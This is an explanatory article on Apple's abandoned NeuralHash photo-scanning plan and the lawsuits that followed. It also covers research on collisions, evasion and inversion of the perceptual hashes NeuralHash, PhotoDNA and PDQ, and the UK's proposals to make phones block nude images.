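Apple published its threat review on 13 August, about a week after announcing the system. Five days later, someone using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a working copy of NeuralHash. *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier, 2021) reports that the code was already in iOS 14.3, an earlier version of the iPhone's operating system. Within hours, the researcher Cory Cornelius produced a collision. Early tests suggested that NeuralHash tolerated some ordinary edits but not others that Apple had said it would.

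Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the final one. In MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), the cryptographer Matthew Green said that Apple might change the function before launch, but he expected the final version to have collisions too. Rescorla gave a good reason to expect this in Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*: similar pictures get similar fingerprints, so an attacker can approach a chosen fingerprint in small steps. Rescorla was surprised only that the function was already on people's phones.

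Whoever made the first collision was free to choose both pictures, but framing someone requires a picture that matches a fingerprint chosen in advance. By early September, a website was displaying matches of this kind, with kitten pictures that all had the same fingerprint as a photo of a dog.

Apple also said that it had designed the system to account for collisions, and that the second fingerprint would catch colliding pictures before an employee saw them. Schneier suspected that Apple had added this check late, because its first documents did not mention it. He may be right, but Apple had announced the check before the collision, since it appears in the threat review.

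Nicholas Weaver, another researcher quoted by MacRumors, thought attackers could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers with junk. They would need fingerprints from the secret list and more than 30 colliding pictures, and would still have to get past human reviewers. Rescorla considered the list a weaker obstacle, because anyone who already had a listed image could calculate its fingerprint. He agreed that human review would probably prevent most false reports to the police, though it would work less well if reviewers had to examine huge numbers of pictures. Under this design, it looks difficult to frame an innocent person and much easier to overwhelm the reviewers.

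### Outside verification and secrecy

Apple wanted people to trust the system without having to trust Apple. It promised that everyone would receive the same list and software. It also promised to publish the threshold and a root hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the list. Users could compare the published code with the one on their phone. Auditors could visit Apple and confirm that the list contained only fingerprints supplied by the child-safety organisations. Security researchers could inspect the software to check that it compared photos only with this list.

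The last promise conflicts with keeping NeuralHash secret. Rescorla argued that outsiders could not verify the system without studying the fingerprint function, and that they would have to reverse-engineer it because Apple had not published its details. But anyone who understands the function well enough to check it can also look for collisions. The person who recovered NeuralHash had done roughly what Apple said researchers would be able to do. According to 9to5Mac, Apple itself said that it had never intended the algorithm to be secret.

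Apple therefore relied instead on keeping the second fingerprint function secret. Rescorla pointed out that this check would help only while it remained secret, because an attacker who knew both functions might make a picture that matched on both. Apple had some chance of keeping the second function secret because it stayed on the servers. Uploaders did not see its results, so they could not study it by sending in test pictures. Apple could also replace it without changing anything on users' phones. It thus came close to meeting both conditions that Carlini and colleagues set for a legitimate secret.

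The two functions also had to make different mistakes. The second check would add little if pictures that collided under NeuralHash tended to collide under the second function too. Rescorla guessed that the functions had a similar structure, and he suggested that Apple publish how often their errors overlapped.

The second check, on the server, was the part of the system best protected against attackers, but its secrecy weakened the promise of verification because outsiders could not inspect it for misuse. Rescorla described how Apple could put every country's banned pictures on one worldwide list and use the second check to decide which matches to pursue in each country. Every phone would show the correct root hash, so nobody inspecting the phones would notice.

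He had other doubts about the guarantees. Two governments could satisfy the two-country rule by each getting the same forbidden picture to their own country's organisation. A tampered-with phone could display a false root hash. Apple's hardware and software were closed, so customers already had to trust the company, and he was not sure how useful it was to make one component verifiable.

Apple answered that if a political picture got onto the list, its reviewers would see that it was not CSAM and would not report it. A government would have to corrupt the list and also coerce the reviewers, and Apple said it would refuse both demands. This is a real obstacle, but it depends on the integrity of Apple's staff, and Apple had set out to design a system that did not require people to trust it.

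### What the security proofs covered

Apple published enthusiastic assessments from cryptographers. Pinkas, a pioneer of private set intersection, checked the proofs and judged that the system struck an excellent balance between privacy and usefulness. Bellare (2021), in *The Apple PSI Protocol*, used a different method for a second proof, which measured the protocol's security at the key sizes Apple would use. He explained that such a proof shows that a protocol meets a mathematical definition of security, provided that its building blocks, such as standard encryption, are secure.

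Few people have disputed the security proofs for Apple's matching protocol. The main objection is that the proofs start from a list of image fingerprints and cannot establish what is on it. The protocol would have matched photos of a protest just as securely as photos of abuse if their fingerprints had been on the list. Decentralized Thoughts made the general point that researchers in this field study how to compute something securely, not what to compute or how to check the inputs. MacRumors' *University Researchers Who Built a CSAM Scanning System* (2021) reports that two university researchers who had built a similar system warned against their own design, partly for such reasons.

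Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits, including that a dishonest operator could secretly put extra fingerprints in the table's spare positions, which should hold random points. They wrote that a third party who knew the list could certify the table, but that Apple would deal with the problem outside the cryptography. Decentralized Thoughts noted that the spare positions limited how many entries an operator could smuggle in. It also described a stronger remedy, a zero-knowledge proof that Apple had built the table correctly, which would not reveal any fingerprints. Rescorla was a little surprised that Apple wanted auditors to come to its campus when such a proof might have let anyone check.

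The proofs also did not guarantee a correct result if the phone did not follow the protocol. An owner who had taken control of the phone's software could send worthless vouchers to conceal matches, or could invent matches. Bhowmick and colleagues accepted the risk of concealment because an offender could withhold photos anyway, and wrote that mechanisms outside the protocol would detect invented matches. The system therefore needed the phone to follow Apple's instructions even against its owner's wishes. Rescorla noted that Apple could normally count on this because it controls what software runs on an iPhone.

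Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk, in *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, later traced every piece of information in the system back to its source. Someone at NCMEC chooses the pictures, and no calculation can confirm that they chose properly. Apple's software then passes the fingerprints into the protocol, which doesn't ensure that they are the ones NCMEC supplied. They concluded that Apple's report met the normal standards of cryptography but left out much of what people objected to. Their analysis also has a gap, because it treats NeuralHash as a black box with no guaranteed properties. For its error rates, they cite later tests that found relatively high rates of collisions.

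The same analysis found a leak that had apparently not been discussed publicly. To save space, Apple stored photos using convergent encryption, which derives a file's key from the file itself. If two people store the same file, their encrypted files are identical, so Apple needs to keep only one copy. Suppose Ann and Ben have both uploaded the same listed image, but only Ben has passed the threshold. When Apple opens Ben's voucher, it sees which stored file the voucher belongs to and can then see that Ann has that file too.

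Apple would know about a match in an account below the threshold, which it had promised could not happen, even though Ann's vouchers would still be sealed and the proofs would still hold. Canetti and colleagues add that US law might have obliged Apple to report her, though they stress that they are not lawyers. The leak affects only exact copies of a file, since changing even one pixel produces a different encrypted version. The leak arose because the proofs covered only the matching protocol, not the storage system that Apple would have run alongside it.

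### Cancellation and the lawsuits

Apple postponed the system within weeks of announcing it and dropped it in December 2022. The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit* attributes the delay to warnings from researchers and privacy groups that Apple might later use the scanner for other purposes. Around the time it cancelled the scanner, Apple introduced end-to-end encryption for iCloud data, which prevents the company from searching the photos on its servers. In 2021, the scanner had seemed like a possible way to make such encryption politically acceptable.

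In later court filings, Apple said that it had abandoned NeuralHash to avoid risks to its users' security and privacy, according to 凤凰网's *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责* (2026), a Chinese news report on the case. Yet privacy had been Apple's main argument for the design in 2021. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* page now describes only Communication Safety, which was part of the original announcement. This filter warns children about nude pictures and sends no reports to Apple.

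The cancellation led to lawsuits from people the system was meant to help. In December 2024, two survivors of child abuse, under the pseudonyms Amy and Jessica, sued Apple in California on behalf of a potential group of 2,680 victims. They argued that Apple had allowed images of abuse to keep circulating by failing to introduce the tools it had announced (MacRumors, *Apple Hit With $1.2B Lawsuit Over Abandoned CSAM Detection System*, 2024). Later filings raised the claim to as much as $32.8 billion. In *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman called the affair an apparent unforced error because Apple, by showing that it was willing to scan, had ensured that governments and victims would press it to do so.

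Judge Noël Wise dismissed the first complaint but let the plaintiffs amend it. In July 2026 she permanently dismissed the amended version. She ruled that Apple was protected by Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what their users post or store. According to Cult of Mac, she also noted that no federal law requires companies to build or use CSAM scanners. She wrote that lawmakers could fix the problem but the court could not.

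The plaintiffs' lawyer said they were considering an appeal. West Virginia's attorney general had separately sued Apple in February 2026, accusing it of letting people use iCloud to store and distribute CSAM. The state called it the first such lawsuit by a government body, and it was still pending when Wise ruled.

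## Tests of image fingerprints: NeuralHash, PhotoDNA and PDQ

Apple cancelled its scanner but left NeuralHash on its devices. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) reports that Apple updated the version on Macs around the end of 2023 and has not said what it is for. The paper tests NeuralHash, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ. Many companies use PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash, to find known abuse images, and PDQ does the same job with published code. The tests help to show how far secrecy protects a filter, because outsiders know much more about some of these functions than others.

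### How open each function is

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009, and Microsoft has never published the algorithm. According to Microsoft's *PhotoDNA FAQ*, a third party vets each company that applies to use the cloud service, and Microsoft may audit how customers use it. McKeown and Buchanan compared six perceptual hashing functions on a million photos in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022), but left out PhotoDNA because they could not readily obtain it.

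| | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by its developer | No | Yes, in 2019 | No |
| Where it runs | Mainly on servers | On servers and in some victims' browsers | On Apple devices |
| How outsiders obtained it | A copy leaked in 2021 | Facebook released the code | Researchers extracted it from devices |
| Length of fingerprint | 1,152 bits | 256 bits | 96 bits |
| What counts as a match | A close fingerprint; Microsoft does not disclose the threshold | A fingerprint with at most 31 different bits | An identical fingerprint, in Apple's 2021 plan |

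### Matching by Hamming distance

The Hamming distance between two fingerprints is the number of positions at which their bits differ. Here is an example with 8-bit fingerprints:

| Picture | Fingerprint | Distance from the listed image |
|---|---|---|
| Listed image | 10110010 | 0 |
| Compressed copy | 10110011 | 1 |
| Cropped copy | 10011011 | 3 |
| Unrelated picture | 01110110 | 3 |

If the filter accepts a distance of up to 1, it catches the compressed copy and misses the cropped one. If it accepts up to 3, it catches both copies but also flags the unrelated picture. Of the 256 possible 8-bit fingerprints, 9 are within a distance of 1 from the listed image and 93 are within a distance of 3. Raising the threshold from 1 to 3 therefore increases a random fingerprint's chance of matching from about 4% to 36%.

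Longer fingerprints make it easier to tell copies of a picture from unrelated ones. Ideally, each bit of an unrelated picture's fingerprint has a 50% chance of matching the listed one, so about half the bits differ. McKeown and Buchanan made about 50 million comparisons between unrelated photos and found that PDQ and NeuralHash both came close to this ideal. PDQ's distances clustered especially tightly around one half, which leaves few unrelated pairs near its threshold for a match. PDQ's documentation, as quoted on the software package catalogue pkg.go.dev, sets that threshold at 31 differing bits. If each of the 256 bits independently had a 50% chance of matching, two unrelated pictures would be that close about once in 10^37 comparisons.

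A PhotoDNA fingerprint is a series of numbers from 0 to 255, so software has to compare two fingerprints by measuring how far apart their numbers are instead of counting different bits. Choosing a threshold involves the same trade-off.

### Innocent images that match

A 96-bit fingerprint has 2^96 possible values, so any two pictures have a 1 in 2^96 chance of colliding. But N pictures form about N²/2 pairs, so the first chance collision should come after only about 2^48 pictures, or 280 trillion. This estimate is called the birthday bound because the same reasoning explains why a group of just 23 people, who form 253 pairs, is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday.

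Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no NeuralHash collisions among 202,599 pictures without people. Among the same number of celebrity portraits, they found 12 collisions between clearly different pictures, the first after about 2^16 (some 70,000) evaluations. That is about four billion times sooner than expected from the birthday bound. They also tested blurred pictures, because abusers may blur faces to hide their identity, and heavy blurring raised the number of collisions to 270.

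For faces, NeuralHash's bits don't behave like the independent coin tosses that the birthday bound assumes. Thirty of the 96 bits had the same value in more than 65% of the portraits. With that bias alone, the first collision would still be expected only after about 12 trillion pictures. Most of the shortfall comes from bits that tend to change together, so that each adds little information to the others. The researchers estimate that, for portraits, the 96 bits are equivalent to about 31 independent ones.

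PhotoDNA also produced false matches, despite its much longer fingerprint. Microsoft doesn't disclose its matching threshold, so the researchers used two from earlier studies. The stricter one produced 1 false match among the portraits, and the looser one produced 32. They estimated that the fingerprint's 1,152 bits were equivalent to about 34 independent bits at the stricter threshold and 29 at the looser one.

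A photo's risk of a false match depends on how many fingerprints the filter compares it with. These results and the researchers' model imply that a portrait checked against a million others would have about a 0.06% chance of a false match under NeuralHash. Under PhotoDNA, the chance would be 0.005% or 0.16%, depending on the threshold.

The NeuralHash figure is hard to reconcile with Apple's own test, which found 3 false matches in 100 million photos. If one in a hundred of those photos had been a portrait of this kind, and the list had held another million such portraits, Apple should have seen about 600 false matches. Celebrity portraits probably resemble each other far more than ordinary photos resemble abuse images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that their portraits are a narrow sample and that real abuse images may produce fewer errors. They asked organisations that hold such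 images to help with a test, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper. The computer-vision company Roboflow had already found natural collisions in NeuralHash in 2021, in a large general collection of pictures called ImageNet, although Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe theirs as the first. Roboflow judged the error rate plausibly similar to Apple's.

In 2008, Microsoft, Farid and NCMEC required PhotoDNA to misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion. PhotoDNA falls far short of this for portraits, because the limit applies to each image and a filter compares each image with every entry on its list. The portraits form about 20 billion pairs, and the stricter threshold produced a single false match among them. That error rate per comparison is not far from one in 50 billion, but the error rate per image is higher and will rise as the list grows.

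A false match harms the owner of the innocent picture. A stranger may look at the picture, and the owner may lose access to an account while appealing.

### Missed images

When a filter misses a copy of a picture, the copy keeps circulating and the person in it is harmed. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel identified 4,629 portraits that were duplicates or near-duplicates of others. NeuralHash missed about two-thirds of them. PhotoDNA missed 24% at the stricter threshold and 18% at the looser one. The looser threshold caught 294 more duplicates but also produced 31 more false matches.

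Nobody had altered these pictures to evade a filter. But some of the near-duplicates were different photos of a very similar pose, which a filter for known images would not strictly need to catch. Apple's requirement that fingerprints be identical also made matching harder for NeuralHash.

### What secrecy does and does not protect

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel only needed to be able to run each function, not to know how it worked. Nobody had reverse-engineered the updated NeuralHash on Macs, yet it produced the same number of collisions as the old version on unblurred portraits and more on blurred ones. Apple reproduced all the results.

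Secrecy could not have prevented these collisions, because they occur in unaltered pictures. It can only stop outsiders from measuring how often they happen, as it did for years with PhotoDNA. The researchers could find no published method behind Farid's public estimate of one error in 50 billion for PhotoDNA. They want companies to publish the designs of fingerprint functions and the procedures for testing them.

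Secrecy is more useful against people who alter a picture on purpose. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on eight learned hash functions, including NeuralHash. On average, 98.6% of evasion attempts succeeded with white-box access and 20.6% without it. For NeuralHash, the figures were 100% and 35%. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) also found PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash fairly robust to evasion when attackers could not see inside them and faced realistic limits.

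A function on a phone loses much of this protection, and one on a server keeps it only until somebody leaks or reconstructs the design. PhotoDNA leaked in 2021. In March 2026, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel published the first mathematical description of a function that gave the same fingerprints as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images, in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*. They concluded that PhotoDNA is unreliable against both deliberate evasion and deliberate false matches.

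PhotoDNA also doesn't meet Carlini and colleagues' criterion that a legitimate secret should be easy to replace. A new function's fingerprints would not be comparable with the old ones, so someone with legal access to the abuse images would have to fingerprint every listed image again.

### Fingerprints that reveal something of the picture

A third kind of failure, in which someone turns a fingerprint back into a picture, harms the people whose pictures are on the list. NCMEC's Take It Down service helps people remove sexual images of themselves taken before they were 18, and StopNCII.org does the same for adults. The victim's own device makes the fingerprint and sends only that to the service, which shares it with participating platforms. This on-device component serves the user, but it keeps the picture private only if nobody can reverse the fingerprint.

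Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, tested PDQ, which Take It Down uses, along with PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and an older, simpler function. Using 1,000 training images of celebrity faces, they produced approximate portraits from the fingerprints made by all four functions. The portraits often showed the right hair colour, hair length and face shape, and some of the background.

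They scored each reconstruction by the share of its fingerprint bits that matched the original's. The average was 60% for pictures rebuilt from PDQ fingerprints and 74% for those from PhotoDNA. Even unrelated pictures match on about half their bits, so the study is too generous in treating a score of 50% as recovery of half the picture's features. The PDQ average is therefore only modestly better than chance, and some of that difference may come from features that all portraits share. The example pictures are more convincing evidence than the scores. The study did not test pictures of bodies.

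Other evidence on PhotoDNA is mixed. Madden and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could not tell from a PhotoDNA fingerprint what kind of thing the picture showed, though researchers in other studies had done this with NeuralHash. However, Deryck and colleagues recovered the rough shapes of images from PhotoDNA fingerprints.

Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 and received no reply. In July 2026, NCMEC was still telling users that nobody could recreate an image from its fingerprint, and Microsoft makes a similar claim about PhotoDNA in its FAQ. It would be more accurate to tell a teenager deciding whether to use the service that nobody could recreate the image exactly, but someone might recover a rough likeness.

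The researchers advise victims to think carefully before submitting images that are not yet online, because the fingerprint creates a risk they may not otherwise face. But for someone facing blackmail, the main reason to use such a service is to act before the image appears online.

They propose private set intersection as a remedy, so that a platform would learn only which submitted fingerprints matched pictures it already stored. Existing protocols are too slow for platforms with billions of pictures, and the researchers knew of none that used both kinds of shortcut this case allows. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that longer fingerprints may reduce collisions but give away more about the picture, so shortening them to reveal less could cause more collisions.

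### Making the functions harder to fool

One defence is to train a new hash function whose resistance can be proved. CertPHash, which Yang and colleagues published in 2025, guarantees that a match survives any alteration below a certain size. Sun and colleagues tested two versions. About 94% of attacks with white-box access succeeded, because they made larger changes than the guarantee covers, while none succeeded without it. One version also wrongly matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs, and the other, based on PDQ, matched all of them, so it could not distinguish pictures. The results are for one configuration, and Sun and colleagues have a competing defence.

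That competing defence, DualShield, works with existing functions and has two parts. Before an image is published, its owner changes it slightly so that later copies are easier to recognise. When someone uploads a picture, the platform compares many slightly noisy versions of it with noisy versions of the original and accepts the majority result.

| Average over eight functions | No defence | Noisy comparison only | Both parts |
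|---|---|---|---|
| Successful evasion with white-box access | 98.6% | 43.8% | 11.8% |
| Successful evasion without it | 20.6% | 18.0% | 1.3% |

DualShield left false matches almost unchanged, but it made some functions worse at recognising copies with ordinary edits such as cropping and rotation. The share of these copies that NeuralHash missed rose from zero to 7.7%, and for the worst-affected function it rose from 0.5% to 23.6%. The repeated comparisons also need more computing power, and for some functions the changes to the published image were visible.

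These drawbacks may be acceptable for copyright or news photos. But nobody can prepare abuse images before the abuser shares them, so only the noisy comparison remains, and it is much less effective by itself. It also requires noisy versions of the original image. Platforms usually hold only the original's fingerprint, so the curator of the list would have to supply many fingerprints for each image.

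### Second fingerprints and human review

Institutions can also add checks to a weak function, as Apple planned to do with a second fingerprint on its servers. A second function that wrongly confirms only one in a thousand of the first one's false matches would remove the rest. But requiring a picture to match on both functions also means missing more images. If each function misses 20% of altered copies and their mistakes are independent, the two together would miss 36%.

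A filter could instead act when either function matches, which would make evasion harder but add false matches. McKeown and Buchanan cite earlier findings that pictures altered to fool a learned function seldom fool a hand-designed one, and vice versa, so pairing one of each might work well. NeuralHash is learned, while PDQ and PhotoDNA are hand-designed.

In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested methods for tracing a picture back to its source, using collections of up to 98,985 images. The best method recognised 75.5% of altered copies while wrongly matching one pair in 10 million. Adding a second check, on whether the details of two pictures lined up, did not catch more copies at the same rate of false matches.

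Human reviewers can catch false matches that two functions share, because they judge what the picture shows. Young and colleagues similarly found fingerprinting unsuitable for automatically verifying where media came from with high confidence, but useful to experts investigating by hand. According to StopNCII.org's *FAQ*, participating platforms also review a matching picture before acting on it.

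Meta reported a false-positive rate of 0.12% after appeals for 2024. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider this rate consistent with their estimates for PhotoDNA, though it may miss errors that nobody contested. They add that Meta achieves this rate through extensive human checking and by temporarily storing pictures it flagged by mistake.

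## Nudity filters on phones, from optional warnings to compulsory blocking

Fingerprint matching cannot detect a new nude picture that a stranger sends a child or persuades the child to take, so phones use a learned classifier to look for nudity. Apple announced such a filter in August 2021, together with a plan to match photos against known abuse images, but released only the filter. Google added one to Android in late 2024. Both filters warn the user, but most users can carry on anyway. The British government wants to replace the warning with a block that children cannot lift, so the filter would have to work even when the phone's owner wants it to fail.

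### What Apple's and Google's filters do

According to Apple, its Communication Safety filter for children checks photos and videos in Messages, AirDrop, FaceTime and shared albums, and when a child picks something to share in some other companies' apps. The filter originally checked for nudity, and from iOS 27 it also checks for gore and violence.

When a 15-year-old receives a nude picture in Messages, the phone classifies the picture and blurs it before showing it. The phone also displays a warning with ways to get help, such as messaging a trusted adult, leaving the conversation or blocking the sender. If the child still wants to look, the phone asks for confirmation and then shows the picture. If a parent has set a passcode, a child under 13 also needs the parent to enter it. The phone gives similar warnings before a child sends a nude picture.

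Apple receives neither the picture nor any sign that the phone flagged it, unless the child reports the sender. Reporting, an option also added in iOS 27, sends the picture to Apple for review. Apple may then act against the sender's account or pass the report to the police. Communication Safety is on by default for under-18s, and adults can turn on a similar warning for themselves.

On Android, a component called SafetyCore provides the classifier. According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, it runs only when an app asks it to classify something, and Google receives neither the content nor the result. Google Messages uses it to blur nude pictures and videos, and to warn people who are about to send or forward one. Adults have to turn these warnings on. Teenagers have them on by default and can turn them off, unless a parent supervises the account (Android Central's *Google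 Messages now finally shields you from surprise nudes*). Even a supervised child can still send the picture by choosing "Yes, send" at the warning (Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users*).

The Hacker News (2025) reported that the developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, said SafetyCore does not do client-side scanning and mainly supplies models for other apps to use. That description is fair for an adult's phone, where the owner chooses whether to get warnings and nobody else learns the classifier's result. It fits less well if a government requires the same classifier and specifies what it must block.

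### Apple's argument for a filter that sends nothing out

In its 2021 threat review, Apple argued that errors and attacks would do limited harm because no data left the phone automatically or silently. If the classifier wrongly flagged a harmless picture, even one the sender had altered to trigger the filter, a teenager who chose to look would just see that picture. No stranger would examine it, and nobody would lose an account. Under Apple's photo-matching plan, by contrast, Apple's reviewers would have seen a person's pictures after enough false matches.

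In Apple's original design, if a child under 13 went ahead after two warnings, the phone could notify the parents, provided they had asked for this. Apple said parents would be able to recognise a false alarm because the picture would stay on the child's phone. That did not help a child whose picture really was explicit and whose parents were dangerous. The digital-rights group EFF warned that the feature could endanger children and partners in abusive households. Apple removed the notification after such criticism, according to MacRumors. The passcode it has since introduced partly restores parents' involvement, because a young child needs it to open any flagged picture, even one flagged by mistake.

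Apple's argument holds for false alarms, the only errors Apple discussed. If the classifier passes an explicit picture as harmless, the phone neither blurs it nor warns the child. Keeping the classifier's result on the phone does nothing to reduce this harm, and it leaves Apple with no routine way to find out how often these misses happen.

Senders have a reason to cause this kind of mistake, and the filter is on every phone, so they have a copy to study. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) found that an attacker could obtain SafetyCore's model from a phone and change its classifications.

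Apple's reasoning also depended on the user being free to continue. A false alarm does a teenager little harm if they can tap through it, but if they can't, they lose access to the picture even though nothing has left the phone.

### From a British pledge to a promised law

In December 2025, the UK government pledged to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images on their phones. *Protecting young people online at the heart of new VAWG strategy* (VAWG stands for violence against women and girls) describes its plan to do this by working with technology companies and building on existing phone filters and software from SafeToNet, a British company.

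The strategy was more cautious than the pledge. Figueiredo (2025), in *UK strategy avoids urging tech firms to add device-level nudity-blocking tools*, noted that the strategy did not push for requirements on operating systems. In an easy-read version of its action plan, the UK government promised only to make it "harder" for children to see or share nude pictures.

On 8 June 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave the companies three months to act or face legislation. The UK government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* called for phones and tablets, including those already in use, to block nudity across the whole device by default until the user passed an age check. The government threatened fines and, as a last resort, criminal liability for executives. It praised Apple for introducing age checks and turning on its safety features for anyone not verified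 as an adult. But it objected that Apple's nudity detection did not cover the camera, search or other companies' messaging services, so children could still take, view, save and share nude pictures.

The deadline passed under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 8 September the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament that Apple and Google had made "significant commitments". In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, she credited both companies with operating-system changes that would make it harder for children to share nude pictures, and with progress on blocking such pictures instead of blurring them. She also said Apple's age checks prevent children from receiving or sharing nude pictures in iMessage and FaceTime. Apple's general support page describes only a warning, which a teenager can override.

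The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images* reports that Apple said it had shared plans to strengthen Communication Safety, and Google said it was pleased to have made progress. Both companies had also told ministers that the technical and privacy questions were complicated. One worry was that a filter might block holiday photos or a picture meant for a doctor.

Nandy called the companies' proposals a step in the right direction that did not match the scale of the crisis, and committed the government to primary legislation. Her statement focused more on the harm to children than on any particular technical gap. She also misstated a figure, telling Parliament that 91% of "these images" were self-generated, meaning produced by the children themselves, often under pressure. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), the official record, marks the passage as corrected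 the next day. In the government's announcements, 91% is the share of 2024 reports of online child sexual abuse that contained some self-generated content, and these reports can include other material too.

The UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, published on 9 September, sets out the technical demands more clearly. The law would require a block on nude images in every feature of the device, including the camera and other companies' apps. The block would be on by default, and only adults who proved their age could bypass it. Better warnings in Apple's and Google's own apps could not meet these requirements. However, Nandy said the government would reconsider the need for a law if the companies built the protections themselves.

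### When the filter has to hold against its owner

The table compares the two existing filters with the government's plan and with a later proposal by a cross-party group of politicians to block abuse images on adults' devices as well.

| | Apple's Communication Safety | Google Messages warnings | Government plan, September 2026 | Cross-party proposal, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has it | Under-18s by default | Teenagers by default; adults who turn it on | Anyone who has not proved they are an adult | Everyone |
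| What it looks for | Nudity, gore and violence | Nudity | Nudity | Child sexual abuse images |
| Where | Apple's apps and some others | Google Messages | The whole device | All photos and videos on the device |
| How to get past it | Confirm; a parent's passcode for under-13s | Confirm | Prove your age | No exemption for adults |

An adult who turns on a nudity warning will leave it on, install its updates and tolerate occasional false alarms. Their adversary is the person sending unwanted pictures.

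Under a compulsory block, the phone's owner can be an adversary too. Having a copy of the classifier on the phone matters little when the owner wants protection, but a 16-year-old who wants to look at pornography can test it all day and see at once whether an attempt has worked. They need no expertise if somebody else has found a weakness and shared it.

The government wants the block to cover the whole device because an owner who doesn't want it could otherwise switch to an app without it. A warning in one messaging app is useful to someone who uses that app, even if other apps have none. The phone must also refuse its owner's instructions to remove the block. Changing the operating system or borrowing an adult's phone would defeat the block without any attack on the classifier.

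Many of the children the policy is meant to protect neither use filters willingly nor try hard to evade them. For example, a blackmailer may be telling a frightened 13-year-old to send another picture. A warning would still let the child send it, even though they don't want to. Roxy Longworth, who founded the campaign Behind Our Screens, was 13 when someone coerced her into sending intimate pictures that were later shared without her consent. She said in the December announcement that controls like these would have spared her the coercion and blackmail.

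Compulsory blocking adds most to optional warnings when someone is pressuring a child for nude pictures. If the camera will not take the picture, the child cannot give in to the demand on that phone. An experienced abuser might coach the child around the block, but that would take more than one tap. A filter that a motivated 16-year-old can defeat may therefore still protect a coerced 13-year-old. The government's promise to make nude pictures "impossible" for all children obscures this difference, because the filter would fall short of the promise if the 16-year-old defeated it, even if it often protected children who were being coerced.

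### What the age check costs

Under the government's plan, a phone treats everyone as a child until they prove otherwise. The main loss of privacy therefore falls on adults and comes from the age check, which requires someone to assess evidence about the person, whereas the filter can classify every picture without sending anything off the phone.

The Home Office promised "no data collection, no monitoring and no reporting", according to The Record's *UK gives big tech 3 months to create device controls*. That promise is plausible for the filter, but whether the age check could also meet it depends on the method, which was still undecided in September. Britain's existing age checks for pornography sites are not reassuring. They have required adults to supply selfies, identity documents, credit cards or other proof, and they prompted a surge in the use of VPNs, which can make a user appear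 to be in another country (TechSpot's *Signal attacks UK plan to scan devices for nude images* (2026)). The surge suggests that many people will avoid a control if they can buy a simple way around it.

The timing of an age check also affects how much it reveals. If everyone proves their age when they set up a phone, the check reveals only that the owner is an adult, but if the phone asks for proof when it first blocks a nude picture, the request shows that this person wanted to see or take one. A single check that unlocks the whole device would also reveal less than separate checks in each app.

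An adult who has no suitable document, or does not want to hand one over, would still have the child's block on their own camera. An age check also covers only the person who set up the device, so a child who borrows a verified parent's tablet would have no block. Checking again each time someone picks up the device would close this gap but would intrude much more on privacy.

### How accurate the filters are

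Neither Apple's support page nor Google's gives an error rate for its classifier. In the June announcement, SafeToNet's chairman, Richard Pursey, called the company's HarmBlock software tamperproof and a proven example. He said it works on live video and that no data enters or leaves the application. The government said it blocks nude content and prevents photography if the camera detects a child. Neither Pursey nor the government gave an error rate for HarmBlock, and SafeToNet stands to gain from a law that requires such software.

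For *UnsafeBench* (2024), independent researchers tested seven open-source image classifiers on pictures the classifiers had previously judged correctly, now altered in several ways. Conventional classifiers judged 29% to 51% of the altered pictures correctly, while those built on vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, judged 56% to 73% correctly. The study did not include classifiers from Apple, Google or SafeToNet, so its figures cannot be applied to phones. The results do suggest a difficulty for phones, since the more robust classifiers tend to be larger, and a filter that checks everything on the screen has to be small and fast.

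Errors on ordinary pictures matter more to most users. Suppose a classifier far better than the typical ones in Scheffler and Mayer's survey wrongly flags 1 harmless picture in 1,000, and a child sees 300 pictures a day across all apps. The phone would wrongly flag about two a week. For a million such children, that would be 300,000 errors a day. These errors are small annoyances if the filter only warns, but if it blocks, the child cannot see, take or send the picture until someone lifts the block.

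No threshold makes it "impossible" to view nudity. If the filter missed 2% of explicit pictures, someone who scrolled past 200 of them would still see about four.

Even a perfectly accurate filter would block some legitimate pictures. A 17-year-old who photographs a rash for a doctor may have taken a nude picture, which the filter would block. Better training cannot solve this, because the pixels don't show why the picture was taken. The law would need an exception, but a blackmailer could tell a child to use any exception available to them.

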